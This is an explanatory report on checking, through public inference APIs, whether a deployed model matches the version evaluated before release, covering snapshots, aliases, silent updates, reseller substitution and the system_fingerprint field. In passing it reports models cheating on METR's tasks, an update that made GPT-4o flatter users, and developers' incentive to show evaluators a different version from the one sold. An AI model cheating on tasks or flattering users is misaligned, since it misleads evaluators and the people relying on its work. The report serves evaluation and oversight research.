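# Re-running evaluations through an inference API to check that a deployed model is the one that was tested

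## What does it mean for a deployed model to be the one that was tested?

AI companies often let outside organisations test a new model before its release. Customers later use the model through an inference API, which lets them send inputs to a model running on the provider's computers and receive its outputs. An evaluator can repeat the tests through the API to check whether the deployed model still behaves like the tested one. This requires little more than a customer account, but the result depends on how one defines "the same model".

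For example, METR, a research organisation that measures the length of tasks AI systems can complete on their own, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before it reached the public API. According to METR (2026), OpenAI provided API access to the final version, to a "railfree" version (the name suggests that its safeguards were reduced or removed), and to the raw chain of thought, the working text that the model produces before its answer. On 26 June 2026, METR published its view that Sol would not enable fully automated AI research and development. The measurement behind this view was uncertain because it depended heavily on how cheating was counted. METR estimated that Sol succeeds half the time on software tasks about 11.3 hours long if cheating counts as failure, and more than 270 hours long if it counts as success.

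Sol arrived on the public API on 9 July, according to OpenAI's *Changelog*. Suppose somebody wants to know at the end of July whether METR's finding covers the model customers are calling. METR had access to the special versions through its arrangement with OpenAI. Everybody else has only an endpoint, which is an address of an inference API that is supposed to serve a named model. This endpoint accepts the name gpt-5.6-sol and returns text.

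### What goes into an answer

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Software draws one token according to those probabilities, which is called sampling, then adds it to the text and repeats the step.

Temperature controls how randomly the software draws each token. The software raises each token's probability to the power of 1 divided by the temperature, then rescales the results so that they sum to 1. Suppose the only candidates for the next token have probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. A temperature of 1 leaves these unchanged. At 0.5, the software squares and rescales them, which gives about 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02. At 0, it takes the most likely token every time. Some APIs return log probabilities along with the text. The logarithm of 0.6, for example, is about −0.51.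 Adding up the log probabilities of all the tokens in an answer gives the log probability of the whole answer.

Because of sampling, an unchanged model can give different answers to the same prompt. Setting the temperature to 0 or fixing the seed (the number that starts the random draw) reduces this variation. Abraham and Bucknall (2026) point out in *Silent Updates* that such controls work within one fixed version of a model and don't guarantee that the provider will still be serving that version next month.

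The probabilities come from the model's weights, the large set of numbers that training adjusts. A checkpoint is a copy of the weights saved at one moment in training, and one product name can cover several checkpoints. The UK's AI Security Institute reports that a newer checkpoint of Anthropic's Mythos Preview, which it tested under the old name, completed a simulated cyberattack that no model had completed before, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts.

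A snapshot is a model version that the provider says is fixed and that customers can call by its own identifier. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page describes snapshots as a way to keep performance and behaviour consistent, and lists one undated identifier, gpt-6-astra. An alias is a name that the provider may later point to a different snapshot. Their identifiers can look alike. Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning* describes claude-sonnet-4-5 as an alias and claude-sonnet-4-6 as a snapshot.

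A good deal of machinery sits between the weights and the customer. The serving configuration is everything that shapes an answer, and Ristea and Mavroudis (2026), in *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*, count among its parts:

- the weights
- system prompts, which are standing instructions that the provider puts ahead of the user's text
- retrieval of outside documents, and tools
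- classifiers that catch misuse, and other safety filters
- sampling settings
- serving software, hardware, and the routing that decides which machine or model handles a request

*Ventor-QTest* (2026), a method for checking hosted models, similarly divides a provider's claim into model family, checkpoint, numerical precision, decoding and serving settings, and API behaviour, such as the format of tool calls. Precision matters because a provider can save memory by storing the weights with fewer digits, which shifts the model's output probabilities.

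Some safeguards are trained into a model's weights, and others run outside the model. OpenAI describes combining trained refusals with separate classifiers at the system level. New refusal training changes the weights and a new classifier does not, but a customer whose request fails may be unable to tell which one caused the failure.

### Same weights, same configuration, same behaviour

The claim that the deployed model is the tested one can mean that the weights are the same, that the whole serving configuration is the same, or that the behaviour is the same on the property tested. An identical configuration implies identical weights and, apart from random variation in sampling, identical behaviour. But neither identical weights nor identical behaviour on the tested property implies an identical configuration.

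Models with different weights can behave alike on some evaluations. In August OpenAI replaced ChatGPT's default model, GPT-5.5 Instant, with an updated GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), the system card for the change, compares the new model with the June version of the old one. On prompts about violent wrongdoing, the share of acceptable answers was 0.967 for the old model and 0.959 for the new one. Among the categories of disallowed content, OpenAI found statistically significant differences only for gore and sexual material. But on a test of medical answers for clinicians, Sol scored 54.0 and GPT-5.5 Instant scored 38.4. An evaluator who re-ran only the prompts about violence would have had no reason to suspect that the model had been replaced.

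The configuration around a model's weights can also change without affecting the tested behaviour, even when the weights stay the same. Anthropic states that the weights behind a model identifier stay fixed, but that the request router, safety classifiers and sampling logic may change, occasionally with minor differences that users can observe. If a model solved 70 of 100 coding problems when tested and still does after Anthropic installs a new router, the coding result holds even though the configuration is no longer identical.

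But the safeguards and filters around a model can greatly affect how it behaves. Anthropic says that Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 are the same underlying model with different safeguards. When a request to Fable 5 touches certain topics, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead, which Anthropic says happens in under 5% of sessions on average. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) lists the topics as certain requests about hacking, biology, chemistry and distillation (using a model's answers to train another model). An evaluator who measured hacking skill on Mythos 5 and repeated the test on Fable 5 would therefore be partly grading Opus 4.8, while a history quiz should give the same results on both. Abraham and Bucknall note that Microsoft's Azure service turns on a content filter by default that OpenAI's own API does not have, so the same GPT-5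 deployment behaves differently depending on who sells it.

The kind of sameness an evaluator needs depends on the finding. A refusal rate on the public service describes behaviour, and anyone can measure it again. METR's judgement about Sol drew on versions and working text that ordinary customers do not get. Evaluators often ask for such access because safeguards hide the upper limit of what a model can do (Bucknall, Trager and Osborne, 2025, *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*). Outsiders cannot repeat that part of the work, and it applies to the public model only if the weights are the same, or close enough that the abilities are the same. If the public model matches on the tests outsiders can repeat, that is indirect evidence that it would also match on the tests they cannot, and the strength of that evidence depends on which tests were chosen.

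### Bound and unbound claims

Ristea and Mavroudis describe this problem with terms from software security, where a report about a flaw names the exact versions that have it. A resolution is a rule that maps an identifier to one system configuration, or to nothing if the identifier no longer works. An identifier has referential stability over a context if it maps to the same configuration every time anyone uses it within that context. The context may be a span of time, a country, a group of users, or a mixture of these. A claim about a system is bound if its identifier maps to a configuration and is stable over the context in which people mean to rely on the claim. Otherwise, the claim is unbound.

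An unbound claim may be true of the configuration that somebody tested, but later readers have no procedure for finding that configuration again. In August, for example, ChatGPT got a new version of Sol while Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, kept the July one, and both versions were called GPT-5.6 Sol. From that day, a claim about "GPT-5.6 Sol" meant for users of both products was unbound, even if it was true of both versions.

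Under this definition, an identifier is unstable when it leads to *materially* different configurations, and which differences are material depends on the claim. New hardware that changes a token's probability in the fourth decimal place is irrelevant to a finding about hacking skill, but it may matter a lot to a test that uses log probabilities.

One of their cases closely matches the situation of this summer's evaluators. An auditor examines a model through a pre-release API and certifies that it meets some standard. Once the model is on general sale, the auditor wants to know whether it is still the model from the audit, and to be told when it no longer is. With a stable identifier, the auditor can let the certificate stand while the model is unchanged and repeat the audit when it changes. Without one, the auditor must either re-test on a fixed schedule, whether or not anything has changed,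 or treat every use of the model as use of an uncertified system. Both options are burdensome. Auditors are in roughly this position today. Abraham and Bucknall looked at nine providers and found none that lets outsiders trace an API response back to the version in the published evaluation.

### The incentive to swap versions

Ordinary maintenance can change a deployed model enough that a claim about the tested model no longer applies to it, even when everyone acts in good faith. A provider may also have a motive to deploy a different model from the one tested. Bucknall and colleagues describe a tension between how useful a system is commercially and how well it does in external evaluations. For example, a model that refuses many requests may look good to a safety auditor but annoy paying customers. A developer could therefore "swap out" versions, showing one to the evaluator and selling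 another, and do better in both the evaluation and the market than any single version would.

They draw a comparison with Volkswagen, whose cars carried software that recognised the official emissions test from signs such as speed and steering wheel position, and ran the emission controls at lower performance the rest of the time. AI developers would not need such detection software, because they usually know when a test is taking place and the system never leaves their control.

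This argument is about incentives and is not evidence that any developer has done it. Developers may also have more innocent reasons to be vague about versions, since a precise label could reveal details of a model's architecture or later training. Bucknall and colleagues suggest giving each version an arbitrary identifier, which would reveal only whether two versions are the same. This would help prevent confusion, but protecting against a dishonest provider would also require a safeguard such as attestation, a signed statement from trusted hardware about which software and weights produced an output.

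### False alarms and power

Two runs of the same test rarely give the same score, even when the provider is honest. In OpenAI's August comparison, the share of acceptable answers on prompts about extremism fell from 0.943 to 0.906, which OpenAI did not consider a significant difference. Whether a gap of that size is noise depends on how many prompts the test used.

Statisticians start from a null hypothesis, here that nothing has changed. Suppose a model refused 90% of dangerous requests when an evaluator tested it. The evaluator now sends 100 such requests to the public endpoint, having decided in advance to report a change if the model refuses 84 or fewer. Under the null hypothesis the refusal rate is still 90%, and if each request is an independent draw, the model will refuse 84 or fewer about 4% of the time by chance. This is the false-alarm rate, how often the test reports a change when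 there is none. The test's power, how often it detects a real drop, depends on the size of the drop. It is about 87% if the true rate has fallen to 80%, but only about 43% if it has fallen to 85%.

With a larger sample of 400 requests and an alarm at 349 or fewer refusals, the false-alarm rate stays near 4%, and the chance of detecting a drop in the refusal rate to 85% rises to about 91%. A finding of "no significant difference" therefore means little unless we know how large a difference the test could have detected.

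A test's statistical power depends on what changed. The refusal test above would not detect a new model that refuses just as often but knows far more chemistry. The null hypothesis also has to specify which properties are supposed to be the same. If new hardware shifts a few token probabilities, a sensitive test may report a change. An evaluator interested in the serving configuration would count this as a detection, but one interested only in refusals would count it as a false alarm.

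### What evaluators get to see

How powerful a check can be also depends on the evaluator's access to the model. With black-box access, the evaluator can only send text and read the text that comes back. According to Bucknall and colleagues, evaluators commonly call an API that the developer hosts, much as a customer would, though sometimes with looser rate limits, free credits or permission to fine-tune the model. METR had roughly this kind of access to Sol, plus access to the railfree version and the chain of thought.

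Grey-box access gives an evaluator some of the information behind a model's text, and the most useful for comparing models is usually some of the log probabilities. From text alone, an evaluator needs about a hundred answers to learn that a token has a probability of 0.6, give or take 0.1, but a single returned log probability of −0.51 gives the figure at once. Outsiders can also use log probabilities to work out undisclosed details of a model's architecture, so developers have a reason to withhold them.

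White-box access includes the weights, which companies guard most closely. An evaluator who had them could produce a reference sample (answers from the tested model, kept for later comparison) of any size at any time. That would establish what the tested model does, but not which model the public endpoint is serving. The endpoint still returns text and a model name, and the evaluator has only the provider's word that the name is accurate.

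## How do tested and deployed models come to differ, and do version names show it?

A model often changes between its last external test and its release. Evaluators have to finish before the launch, but developers may keep training until shortly before it, so evaluators often test an unfinished version. After the launch, the provider can update the model without changing its name, point an alias at a different snapshot, or introduce a fault in the serving software. Customers who buy access from a reseller may get another company's model. There are documented cases of all of these, and in most of them the name customers used stayed the same.

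### Evaluators receive an earlier checkpoint

Before OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it gave several early versions to the Alignment Research Center, whose evaluation team later became METR. The Center never had the final version. OpenAI acknowledged that the final version could take in longer texts and solve some problems better, and that both improvements were relevant to the weaknesses that had limited the earlier versions. OpenAI concluded that the Center would have to run experiments on the deployed version before anyone could reliably judge GPT-4's dangerous abilities.

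OpenAI gave more detail about o1, a reasoning model from December 2024. The o1 system card, the document in which OpenAI reports the model's safety tests, distinguishes two checkpoints (OpenAI, 2024). OpenAI tested refusals and other safety behaviour on o1-dec5-release. It tested dangerous capabilities on o1-near-final-checkpoint, which outside red-teamers also attacked to find weaknesses. METR, too, had an earlier checkpoint than the released one. After the near-final checkpoint, OpenAI trained the model further to follow formats and instructions better, but did not change the base model. It judged that the earlier results still applied.

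Other results in the same system card cast some doubt on that judgement. On university-level hacking challenges, the near-final o1 solved 13%, while its predecessor o1-preview solved 25%. OpenAI attributed the gap largely to o1-preview's better instruction-following. METR estimated that about 70% of the failures it saw were probably spurious, for instance because the model misused its tools. If poor instruction-following lowered the tested checkpoints' scores, training that improved instruction-following could have raised the released model's scores. OpenAI may have been right that the effect was too small to matter, but finding out would have required repeating the capability tests on the released checkpoint.

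According to the *o3-mini system card*, OpenAI also used a near-final checkpoint for red-teaming and two human evaluations of persuasion, and the launched one for all other tests. In August 2026, OpenAI again took its hacking results for the updated GPT-5.6 Sol from a near-final checkpoint. It said that no new training between that checkpoint and the launch was designed to advance hacking skills. The o1 case suggests that this assurance is weaker than it sounds, because training with a different aim can also affect how well a model does at hacking.

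METR had access to an earlier checkpoint of GPT-4.5 for seven days, according to the model's system card (OpenAI, 2025). METR ran quick experiments and estimated that the model could complete tasks about 30 minutes long half the time. OpenAI also shared some of its internal results, and METR found its own consistent with them. If a developer ran the same benchmark on the checkpoint that outsiders tested and on the launched model, publishing both scores could help readers judge how much the model had changed.

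Evaluators usually have little time, which makes a late change hard to catch. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, a list by miclchen, reports that the biosecurity organisation SecureBio had eight days in April 2026 to assess two pre-release checkpoints of GPT-5.5, and that the UK's AI Security Institute received an early snapshot of Claude Sonnet 4.5 seven days before launch. Claude Opus 4.6 did the research for the list, and miclchen only spot-checked the results. A later checkpoint can differ in ways that matter. When the Institute tested Mythos Preview, only the newer checkpoint completed a simulated cyberattack that no earlier model had completed.

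### The provider updates the model and keeps the name

In April 2025, ChatGPT users noticed that GPT-4o had become unusually agreeable. Ristea and Mavroudis recount that OpenAI traced the problem to a training update that gave too much weight to short-term signs of users' approval, and reversed the update within four days. The model kept the label GPT-4o throughout. A measurement of its tendency to flatter people made a week earlier would have stopped applying without notice, then perhaps applied again after the reversal.

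An evaluator who re-ran the tests on one random day each month would have had about a one in eight chance of testing during those four days. A match on one day is therefore weak evidence about the rest of the month.

Sometimes outsiders can't tell which version of a model was involved in an incident, even afterwards. In late December 2025, reports emerged that xAI's Grok could generate sexualised images of minors, and the European Commission opened proceedings. According to Ristea and Mavroudis, it remains unclear which version of the model produced the images and which version xAI later deployed to fix the problem. A regulator who finds that the current model refuses such requests can't tell from its name whether it is the corrected version or one that never had the fault.

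OpenAI sometimes publishes enough data to show how much a model changes under one name. According to figures it published in August, GPT-5.5 Instant's share of acceptable answers to difficult prompts about gore rose from 0.604 in the original version to 0.797 after the May update and 0.827 after the June update. On hate speech, the share was 1.000 for both earlier versions and fell to 0.965 after the June update. Someone who quotes a gore score for "GPT-5.5 Instant" without a date could be off by 22 percentage points.

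OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 Sol labels the two versions by month, "July" and "August". The label matters because METR reported before the July release that Sol would not enable fully automated AI research. OpenAI did not run its AI self-improvement tests on the August version, reasoning that its capabilities were similar to July's on several other evaluations and that July's were below the threshold for concern. Anyone who applies METR's finding to the August version in ChatGPT is therefore relying on OpenAI's judgement that the two versions are alike.

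The few scores that OpenAI gives for both versions are consistent with this judgement. In a test of predicting which proteins will bind to a target, the July version succeeded on 7.6% of problems within four attempts and the August version on 5.27%. In a test of designing DNA sequences, the scores were 13.7% and 12.55%. Both versions are far below OpenAI's thresholds for concern, which are 30% for the first test and 90% for the second. But these are biology tests, so they are only weak evidence about a model's ability to do AI research.

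Chen, Zaharia and Zou's *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing Over Time?*, which Abraham and Bucknall cite, is an early study of such changes. First released as a preprint in 2023, it compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Many readers took its results as proof that GPT-4 had become less capable. One of its tests asked whether a number was prime, and in the first version of the study every number was prime. Critics pointed out that the March version of GPT-4 nearly always answered yes and the June version nearly always answered no. A model that always answers yes scores 100% on such a test and one that always answers no scores 0%, even though neither can recognise a prime.

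Another of the study's tests checked whether the model's code would run exactly as delivered. The June model had started to wrap its code in formatting marks, so even correct code failed. This showed that the model's behaviour had changed, which would have been enough for an evaluator who only wanted to know whether the model was still the same. Showing that it had lost an ability would have required tests that separated ability from answering habits. An evaluator who re-runs a test and compares only total scores could likewise mistake a change in habits for a lost ability.

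### Aliases move and serving systems break

DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, has offered the identifier deepseek-chat since May 2024. Abraham and Bucknall count ten documented releases behind this identifier over nineteen months. DeepSeek recorded the changes in its public release notes, so a customer who followed them could work out which model was in use on a given date. But an undated evaluation of "deepseek-chat" could describe any of the ten releases.

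Other companies have similar policies. Google tells customers of its cloud service, Vertex AI, that the auto-updated alias of a Gemini model always points to the latest stable version. Groq, which hosts open-weight models, automatically redirects requests for some older Llama identifiers to newer variants.

An evaluator can avoid moving aliases by calling a snapshot instead, as long as the provider keeps it available. Anthropic retired Claude 3 Haiku from its own API on 20 April 2026, while Amazon's Bedrock service listed it until 10 September. Cohere retired one of its models in September 2025, and Bedrock went on serving it for about eleven more months. During those months, an evaluator could still repeat an old test through Amazon, though Amazon's serving configuration may have introduced differences.

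Pinning a snapshot also doesn't protect against faults in the systems that serve it. In August and September 2025, three faults degraded some of the answers from Anthropic's Claude models. Anthropic later explained that one fault sent some requests to servers set up for a different context length (the amount of text a model can take in at once), and another occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions. The faults affected only part of the traffic, so one customer could get normal answers while another got bad ones. Since Anthropic hadn't intended any change, there was no new version to announce, and an evaluator could have noticed the problem only by looking at the answers.

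### A reseller supplies another model

OpenAI, Google and other developers don't sell access to their models in every country, so intermediaries sell it instead. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) calls these services shadow APIs. They sell access to well-known models using their own credentials, bypass regional restrictions and don't disclose where the answers come from. The researchers found 17 such services in the code behind 187 academic papers. Individuals with no verifiable identity ran 15 of them, and four had closed by the time of writing.

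Zhang and colleagues audited 24 endpoints, requesting eight models from each of three popular services. They used LLMmap, a tool that sends a fixed set of questions and finds the known model whose answers are most similar. At 11 endpoints, the closest match was a different model from the one advertised. At three more, the closest match was the right model, but the answers were unusually far from those of the official endpoint.

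Four of the 11 mismatches pointed to another developer's model. For example, GPT-5 at two of the services most resembled GLM-4-9B, a small open-weight model, and GPT-4o-mini at one service resembled Qwen2.5-7B. In the other seven cases, the closest match came from the same developer. Some of these substitutions would save the reseller money, such as two endpoints that were advertised as DeepSeek's reasoning model but behaved like its non-reasoning one. But one service's GPT-5-mini looked like the full-sized GPT-5, and a dishonest reseller has no obvious reason to supply a more expensive model than the customer paid for. That result may be an LLMmap error, since the two models are closely related.

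To measure LLMmap's error rate, Zhang and colleagues set up six endpoints of their own, three honest and three with a substituted model. LLMmap wrongly flagged the honest ones 3% of the time and missed the substitutions 5% of the time. At that false-alarm rate, LLMmap would wrongly flag about one of 24 honest endpoints, far fewer than 11. But the trial did not include GPT-5-mini or GPT-4o-mini, so it provides little evidence of how often LLMmap mistakes a small model for the larger model in the same family. The evidence of substitution is therefore good for the group as a whole but weaker for some individual endpoints. The researchers say that a match supports a conclusion about which model answered but does not prove it.

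Benchmark scores sometimes conflicted with LLMmap's identifications. On MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, Gemini-2.5-flash scored 83.8% through Google's API and about 37% through each of the three resellers, yet LLMmap identified the model as Gemini-2.5-flash at all three. The resellers may have served the right model with different settings, or LLMmap may have been wrong, and the study can't establish which. Different models can also have similar scores. When the researchers tested Qwen2.5-7B itself on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, it scored 42.9%, while the official GPT-4o-mini scored 44.6%. An evaluator who re-ran only GPQA would probably have accepted Qwen2.5-7B as GPT-4o-mini. The difference was much clearer on competition mathematics, where Qwen2.5-7B scored 3.3% and GPT-4o-mini scored 14.4%.

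The study is about resellers and gives no reason to think that OpenAI or Google swaps models on its own API. An evaluator can avoid the problem by buying access from the developer where possible. But researchers who published results from a shadow API may have attributed them to the wrong model, and a later evaluator who uses those results as a baseline will repeat the error.

### What version names establish

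Version names are not reliable enough for an evaluator to take the name from a published evaluation, call it through the API and know that both refer to the same system. Abraham and Bucknall created the Silent Updates Scorecard to measure how far providers are from making this possible. It has 29 questions, such as whether customers can pin an exact version and whether the changelog (the provider's public list of changes) covers changes to safety behaviour. They scored nine companies that sell access to their own models: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI, Mistral, DeepSeek, Cohere and AI21. They also scored seven hosting services, including Amazon's and Microsoft's, on four separate questions about deployment.

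One person did the scoring, using public documents and ordinary API access. The evidence file has more than 270 entries, and each score links to a source, an access date and a verbatim passage. Where documentation was missing or had changed, the scorer used older copies from the Internet Archive. Whenever all nine companies scored zero on a question, the researchers searched for a counterexample before accepting the result. These are some of the findings:

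| What the company does | Companies (of 9) |
|---|---|
| Puts a version or date in its model identifiers | 9 |
| Publishes quantitative safety results | 7 |
| Documents an identifier that customers can pin to a fixed snapshot | 5 |
| Publishes which snapshot each alias points to | 2 |
| Flags safety-relevant changes in its changelog | 2 |
| Names the exact snapshot that it evaluated | 1 (partially) |
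| Lets an outsider link an API response to the evaluation of that version | 0 |

Most of these companies publish safety evaluations but don't connect them to the version that customers call. In the GPT-5 system card, for example, OpenAI reports results for "gpt-5-thinking" and "gpt-5-main", while the API offers a snapshot called gpt-5-2025-08-07. OpenAI doesn't specify in the card which snapshot corresponds to the system it evaluated, so an auditor who calls the API can't tell whether that snapshot should reproduce the published numbers. The link is even weaker for chatbots. Seven of the nine companies run one, and none of the seven discloses which dated snapshot it uses.

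Anthropic gives outsiders some of what they need to tell whether a deployed model is the one that was tested. Starting with the Claude 4.6 generation, its model identifiers refer to fixed snapshots even though they contain no date, and it states in the system card for Claude Opus 4.7 that it ran the evaluations on the final released snapshot. For some dangerous capabilities, however, it reports the highest score from several internal snapshots, including versions without safeguards. This is a reasonable way to estimate the worst the model could do, but if an outsider repeats the test on the public snapshot and gets a lower score, that may simply be because the published score came from another version.

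Even when the model name is exact, the evaluator has to trust the provider to report it honestly. Abraham and Bucknall found no public way, at any of the nine companies, to check the model name in an API response against the weights, system prompt and classifiers that produced the answer.

A co-author audited whether the evidence supported the scorecard's scores but did not score the companies independently, so nobody knows how often two raters would agree. Abraham and Bucknall also give the number of companies that document behaviour changes between versions as both three and four. They use claude-sonnet-4-6 as an example of an alias, but recognise elsewhere that Anthropic documents it as a snapshot. Mistakes like these could shift a company's total by a point or two. The zero for linking responses to evaluations is more reliable, because a single counterexample would overturn it and the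 researchers looked for one. However, it covers only what companies make public, and a company may keep careful internal records. Outsiders may also hesitate to run their own checks, since six of the nine companies have terms of service that could restrict benchmarking.

DeepSeek could put a new model behind deepseek-chat without changing the name, but more reliable identifiers already exist. Replicate, one of the seven hosting services, labels each deployed version with a content hash, a short string computed from the version's contents, so any change to the contents produces a different string. Older versions remain available under their own hashes, so an evaluator can record the hash during a test and use it to call the same version a year later.

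Abraham and Bucknall say that Replicate's content hashes let an evaluator verify that the served version is bit-for-bit identical to the evaluated one. That seems too strong for a customer who receives only text, because checking a hash requires having the hashed contents and computing the hash again. Content hashes keep a version name from later referring to a different version, but the customer still has to trust that Replicate used the version it names.

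Hosts could also disclose more about how they run a model. Together AI is the only one of the seven that publishes the numerical precision it uses for individual models. It serves OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b in a format called MXFP4, which stores most numbers in four bits. Groq serves the same model without stating the precision, so an evaluator who gets different results from the two hosts can't tell whether precision explains the difference.

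### The system_fingerprint field

OpenAI has also offered a more specific identifier than a model name. Responses from its older Completions API include a system_fingerprint field, which OpenAI says identifies the backend configuration that handled the request. OpenAI advised developers to treat a new value as a sign that the underlying system had changed. If the field worked as a version label, an evaluator could record its value during a test and check whether later responses had the same value.

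Ristea and Mavroudis tested this on six model names between 11 March and 10 May 2026. They repeatedly sent the same prompt in batches of 100 requests, at temperature 0 with a fixed seed, from one account and one IP address in the United States. They collected 11,600 values for each name, or 69,600 in total.

| Model name | Share of the most common value | Distinct values |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-4o-2024-05-13 | 18.8% | 37 |
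| gpt-4o-2024-11-20 | 14.8% | 77 |
| gpt-4o-2024-08-06 | 10.2% | 129 |
| gpt-4o | 10.4% | 137 |
| gpt-4.1-2025-04-14 | 8.4% | 163 |
| gpt-4.1 | 7.2% | 223 |

The four names with dates are supposed to refer to fixed snapshots, but even the steadiest of them returned 37 different values. If an evaluator picks two responses at random from the two months, the probability that their values match is the sum of the squares of each value's share of the responses. This sum can't be larger than the biggest share, so the two values would differ at least 81% of the time for gpt-4o-2024-05-13 and almost 93% of the time for gpt-4.1. If the evaluator treated every difference as a change of model, and the weights had in fact stayed the same, all of these differences would be false alarms.

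An outsider with thousands of responses could still use these values to make a good guess about which snapshot an alias points to, although a single value is almost useless. The alias gpt-4o and the snapshot gpt-4o-2024-08-06 had 121 values in common, which is 88% of the alias's values and 94% of the snapshot's. This fits OpenAI's documentation, which said the alias pointed to that snapshot. Similarly, gpt-4.1 shared 156 values with its April 2025 snapshot. The other two GPT-4o snapshots shared no values with any other name.

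But a changing value does not prove that the weights have changed. Ristea and Mavroudis kept everything on their own side constant, so the variation came from OpenAI's side, where the weights are only one of several things that could affect the field. Customers might see two values if OpenAI ran identical weights on two types of hardware, or updated the serving software on half of its machines. It seems unlikely that OpenAI kept dozens of different sets of weights in service under one dated name. Many machines with slightly different setups would be a simpler explanation, although OpenAI has not published exactly what the field means. A constant value would not prove that the weights had stayed the same either, because OpenAI decides what the field records.

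Ristea and Mavroudis conclude that none of the six names, including dated snapshots, leads to a stable enough configuration, but their survey doesn't quite support this. They define an identifier as unstable only if it leads to materially different configurations, and they counted values of system_fingerprint without measuring whether the answers differed. The survey does show that an evaluator can't use system_fingerprint as a version label. OpenAI has since deprecated the field, and its newer Responses API doesn't return it.

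## Which evaluations can an outsider repeat on the public API?

Neither model names nor system_fingerprint values show whether a public endpoint serves the tested model, so an evaluator has to compare the endpoint's answers with the tested model's. This only works with tests that can still be run after the release. Parts of a typical pre-release evaluation can't be repeated because they depend on special model versions, hidden reasoning or settings that ordinary customers don't get.

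| Part of a pre-release evaluation | Can an outsider repeat it on the public API? |
|---|---|
| Harmless questions with checkable answers | Yes, until the provider retires the snapshot |
| Refusals of harmful requests | Yes, but refusals can come from the model or from a classifier |
| Long tasks in which the model uses tools | Usually, at a much higher cost |
| Tests at a fixed temperature, or with log probabilities | Only on some models |
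| Greatest ability at hacking or biology, with safeguards off | No |
| Reading the raw chain of thought | No on Claude Fable 5, which gives a summary at most |
| Behaviour of the company's chatbot | No, because its system prompt and snapshot are secret |

### Dangerous abilities

Evaluators often measure dangerous abilities on a version of the model with its safeguards turned off. METR's "railfree" version of GPT-5.6 Sol seems to have been one. Customers normally can't call such versions. Bucknall and colleagues explain that developers restrict access to them because they could cause harm and damage the developer's reputation.

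Claude Mythos 5 is a partial exception. Anthropic sells it without the safety classifiers that Claude Fable 5 has, but only to organisations it has approved. An approved evaluator could repeat a hacking test on Mythos 5, but the result would apply only to that endpoint, not the one most customers use.

The public model's score on the same hacking test is hard to interpret because the model may refuse some of the problems. Suppose the version tested without safeguards solved 60 of 100 problems, and the public model refuses 50 and solves 30 of the rest. Both have a 60% success rate on the problems they attempted, but if the refused problems were the harder ones, the tested version should have solved more than 60% of the others. An evaluator who kept the result for each problem can correct for this by comparing the two versions on only the 50 problems the public model attempted. The 50 it refused,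 which are probably the ones that matter most, remain unmeasured.

### Refusals and fallback models

Refusals are easier to measure again, and on Anthropic's API an evaluator can tell the model's own refusals from those of a classifier. The model's own refusals arrive as ordinary text. According to Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, when a classifier stops a request, the API returns the stop reason "refusal", usually with a category such as "cyber" or "bio". An evaluator should count the two separately, because more classifier refusals suggest that Anthropic has adjusted a classifier, while more written refusals suggest a change to the model or its system prompt.

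Two of the categories could block tests that have nothing to do with weapons or hacking:

- "frontier_llm" covers requests that could help somebody develop a competing AI model. Anthropic acknowledges that it sometimes catches harmless machine learning work. A test of whether a model can automate AI research consists largely of such work, so the classifier might block parts of it.
- "reasoning_extraction" covers requests for the model's internal reasoning, such as an instruction to fill in a scratchpad before answering. Many older test prompts contain an instruction like this. An evaluator can reword them, but the result is then a slightly different test.

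Customers can also ask the API to pass refused requests to another Claude model. This fallback is off by default, so a blocked request normally ends in a refusal. If the evaluator turns it on and lets Anthropic choose the fallback model, the choice depends on the category and may change over time. Once a conversation has fallen back, Anthropic may send its later turns straight to the fallback model for about an hour. If a classifier interrupts an answer that is being streamed (sent piece by piece), the fallback model continues from the partial text, but without streaming it starts again.

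The simplest way to keep a second model out of the results is to leave fallback off. An evaluator who needs fallback can name a fixed fallback model and check the model field in every response. UK AISI, the government institute that tested Mythos Preview, publishes an evaluation harness called Inspect, which sends tasks to a model, runs any tools and collects the answers. Inspect lets evaluators name fallback models and saves the category of each classifier refusal.

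### Settings and hidden parts

Many methods for comparing models require the evaluator to set the temperature or read log probabilities, which the strongest models often no longer allow. According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, customers can use temperature and log-probability settings only when reasoning effort, which controls how much the model reasons before answering, is set to "none". GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol don't offer "none", so evaluators can't use either setting on them. GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna do offer it, so evaluators can get log probabilities from them, but only with reasoning off. Many customers use these models with reasoning on, but a change in the weights would probably still be detectable with it off.

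Anthropic's newest public model is similarly restricted. The *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* tells customers to omit temperature and two related sampling settings, top_p and top_k. Reasoning is always on, and the guide's list of baseline settings has no option for log probabilities. In August 2025, Claude Opus 4.1 still accepted either temperature or top_p, but not both, according to Anthropic's *Release Notes*. An evaluator who gets special controls before release should therefore also run the tests with the settings that customers will have.

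Evaluators can still control reasoning effort, and they should always set it explicitly. Claude Opus 5.5 uses medium effort by default and Fable 5.2 uses high, so a script that omits the setting runs the two models at different levels. Anthropic notes that such a request succeeds without an error, so the evaluator would see only a different cost, speed and result.

Evaluators who read Claude Fable 5's raw chain of thought before release can't do so afterwards. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, the API returns either a readable summary of the reasoning or, by default, an empty field. If a monitor found signs of deception in the tested model's raw reasoning, repeating the check on summaries would be a different test, because a summary might leave out the sentence the monitor flagged.

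API customers can write their own system prompts, but Abraham and Bucknall point out that outsiders can't inspect the ones that providers use in production. They also found that no provider discloses in its API responses how it routed the request. An evaluator can't recreate a company's chatbot through the API or assume that the chatbot behaves the way the API did in testing.

### Cost and retirement

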